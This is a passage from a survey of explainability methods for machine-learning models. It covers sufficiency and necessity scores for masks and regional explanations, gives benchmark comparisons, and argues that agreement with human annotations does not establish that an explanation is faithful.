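For time series, *Beyond Sufficiency* measures the probability that the predicted label stays the same when only the selected points are kept and changes when random values replace those points. In one epilepsy recording, an earlier method's mask kept half of the points and preserved the prediction. Removing that half lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, so the other half was also enough. Removing the points selected by the new method lowered it by 0.740.

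On three synthetic datasets with known relevant points, the new method had areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.75, 0.92 and 0.86, compared with 0.69, 0.90 and 0.83 for the best competitors. On each dataset, however, at least one competitor found more of the relevant points. During training, the method tests necessity by changing one underlying factor at a time and measuring the drop in confidence. If two independent factors are each enough for the prediction, as in z1 OR z2, changing either one alone has no effect, so this test can miss both.

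*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model's behaviour across many inputs. The method learns a range of outputs, a region of input values, and the features that define that region. The score is the chance that an input inside the region gives an output in the range, multiplied by the chance that an input outside the region gives an output outside the range. A region unrelated to the output can score at most 0.25.

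| Method | Mushrooms | Loan delinquency | Phishing websites | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned regions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Best competitor that learns rules | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| FANS, which scores features | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| LENS, which selects features | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The large gap between the first row and the last two is partly a result of the test. FANS and LENS don't produce regions, so Chen and colleagues built a box around typical values of the features each selected. The rule learners are a fairer comparison, and the advantage over them is much smaller. High scores here also don't show which features mattered for a particular prediction.

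### Why agreement with people doesn't test faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did, and plausible if it looks right to people. Researchers often test explanations by comparing them with words or image regions that people have marked as relevant, and Brinner and Zarrieß evaluate their text masks this way. De Cao and colleagues object that such markings show how people would solve the task, which may not be how the model solves it.

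Judging an explanation by its agreement with human experts is least reliable when the model relies on the wrong features, which is when an explanation would be most useful. The overinterpretation paper mentions a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which were in the photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer. A method that faithfully highlighted the ruler would score badly, while one that highlighted the mole would agree perfectly with doctors and hide the fault.

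Carter and colleagues tested a network that scored aroma on beer reviews, including some in which a person had marked the sentences about aroma. When they kept only those sentences, the network's score often fell too far to support its original decision. The subsets found by their method overlapped more with the marked sentences in reviews where those sentences did preserve the score, with a correlation of 0.49. Low overlap can therefore mean that the network relied on words the person hadn't marked, rather than that the subset is a wrong explanation of its decision.

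Synthetic tests have a similar weakness if they treat the features that generated the labels as the correct answer, as Dynamask's second experiment did. De Cao and colleagues avoided this in the counting task by examining the network's own hidden states.

Human markings can still show whether a model relies on the same evidence as people, if other tests have already supported the explanation method. De Cao and colleagues first ran the counting test, then compared DiffMask's results for a BERT sentiment classifier with people's ratings of individual words. They found that strongly positive and strongly negative words stayed in the mask for more layers than neutral ones.
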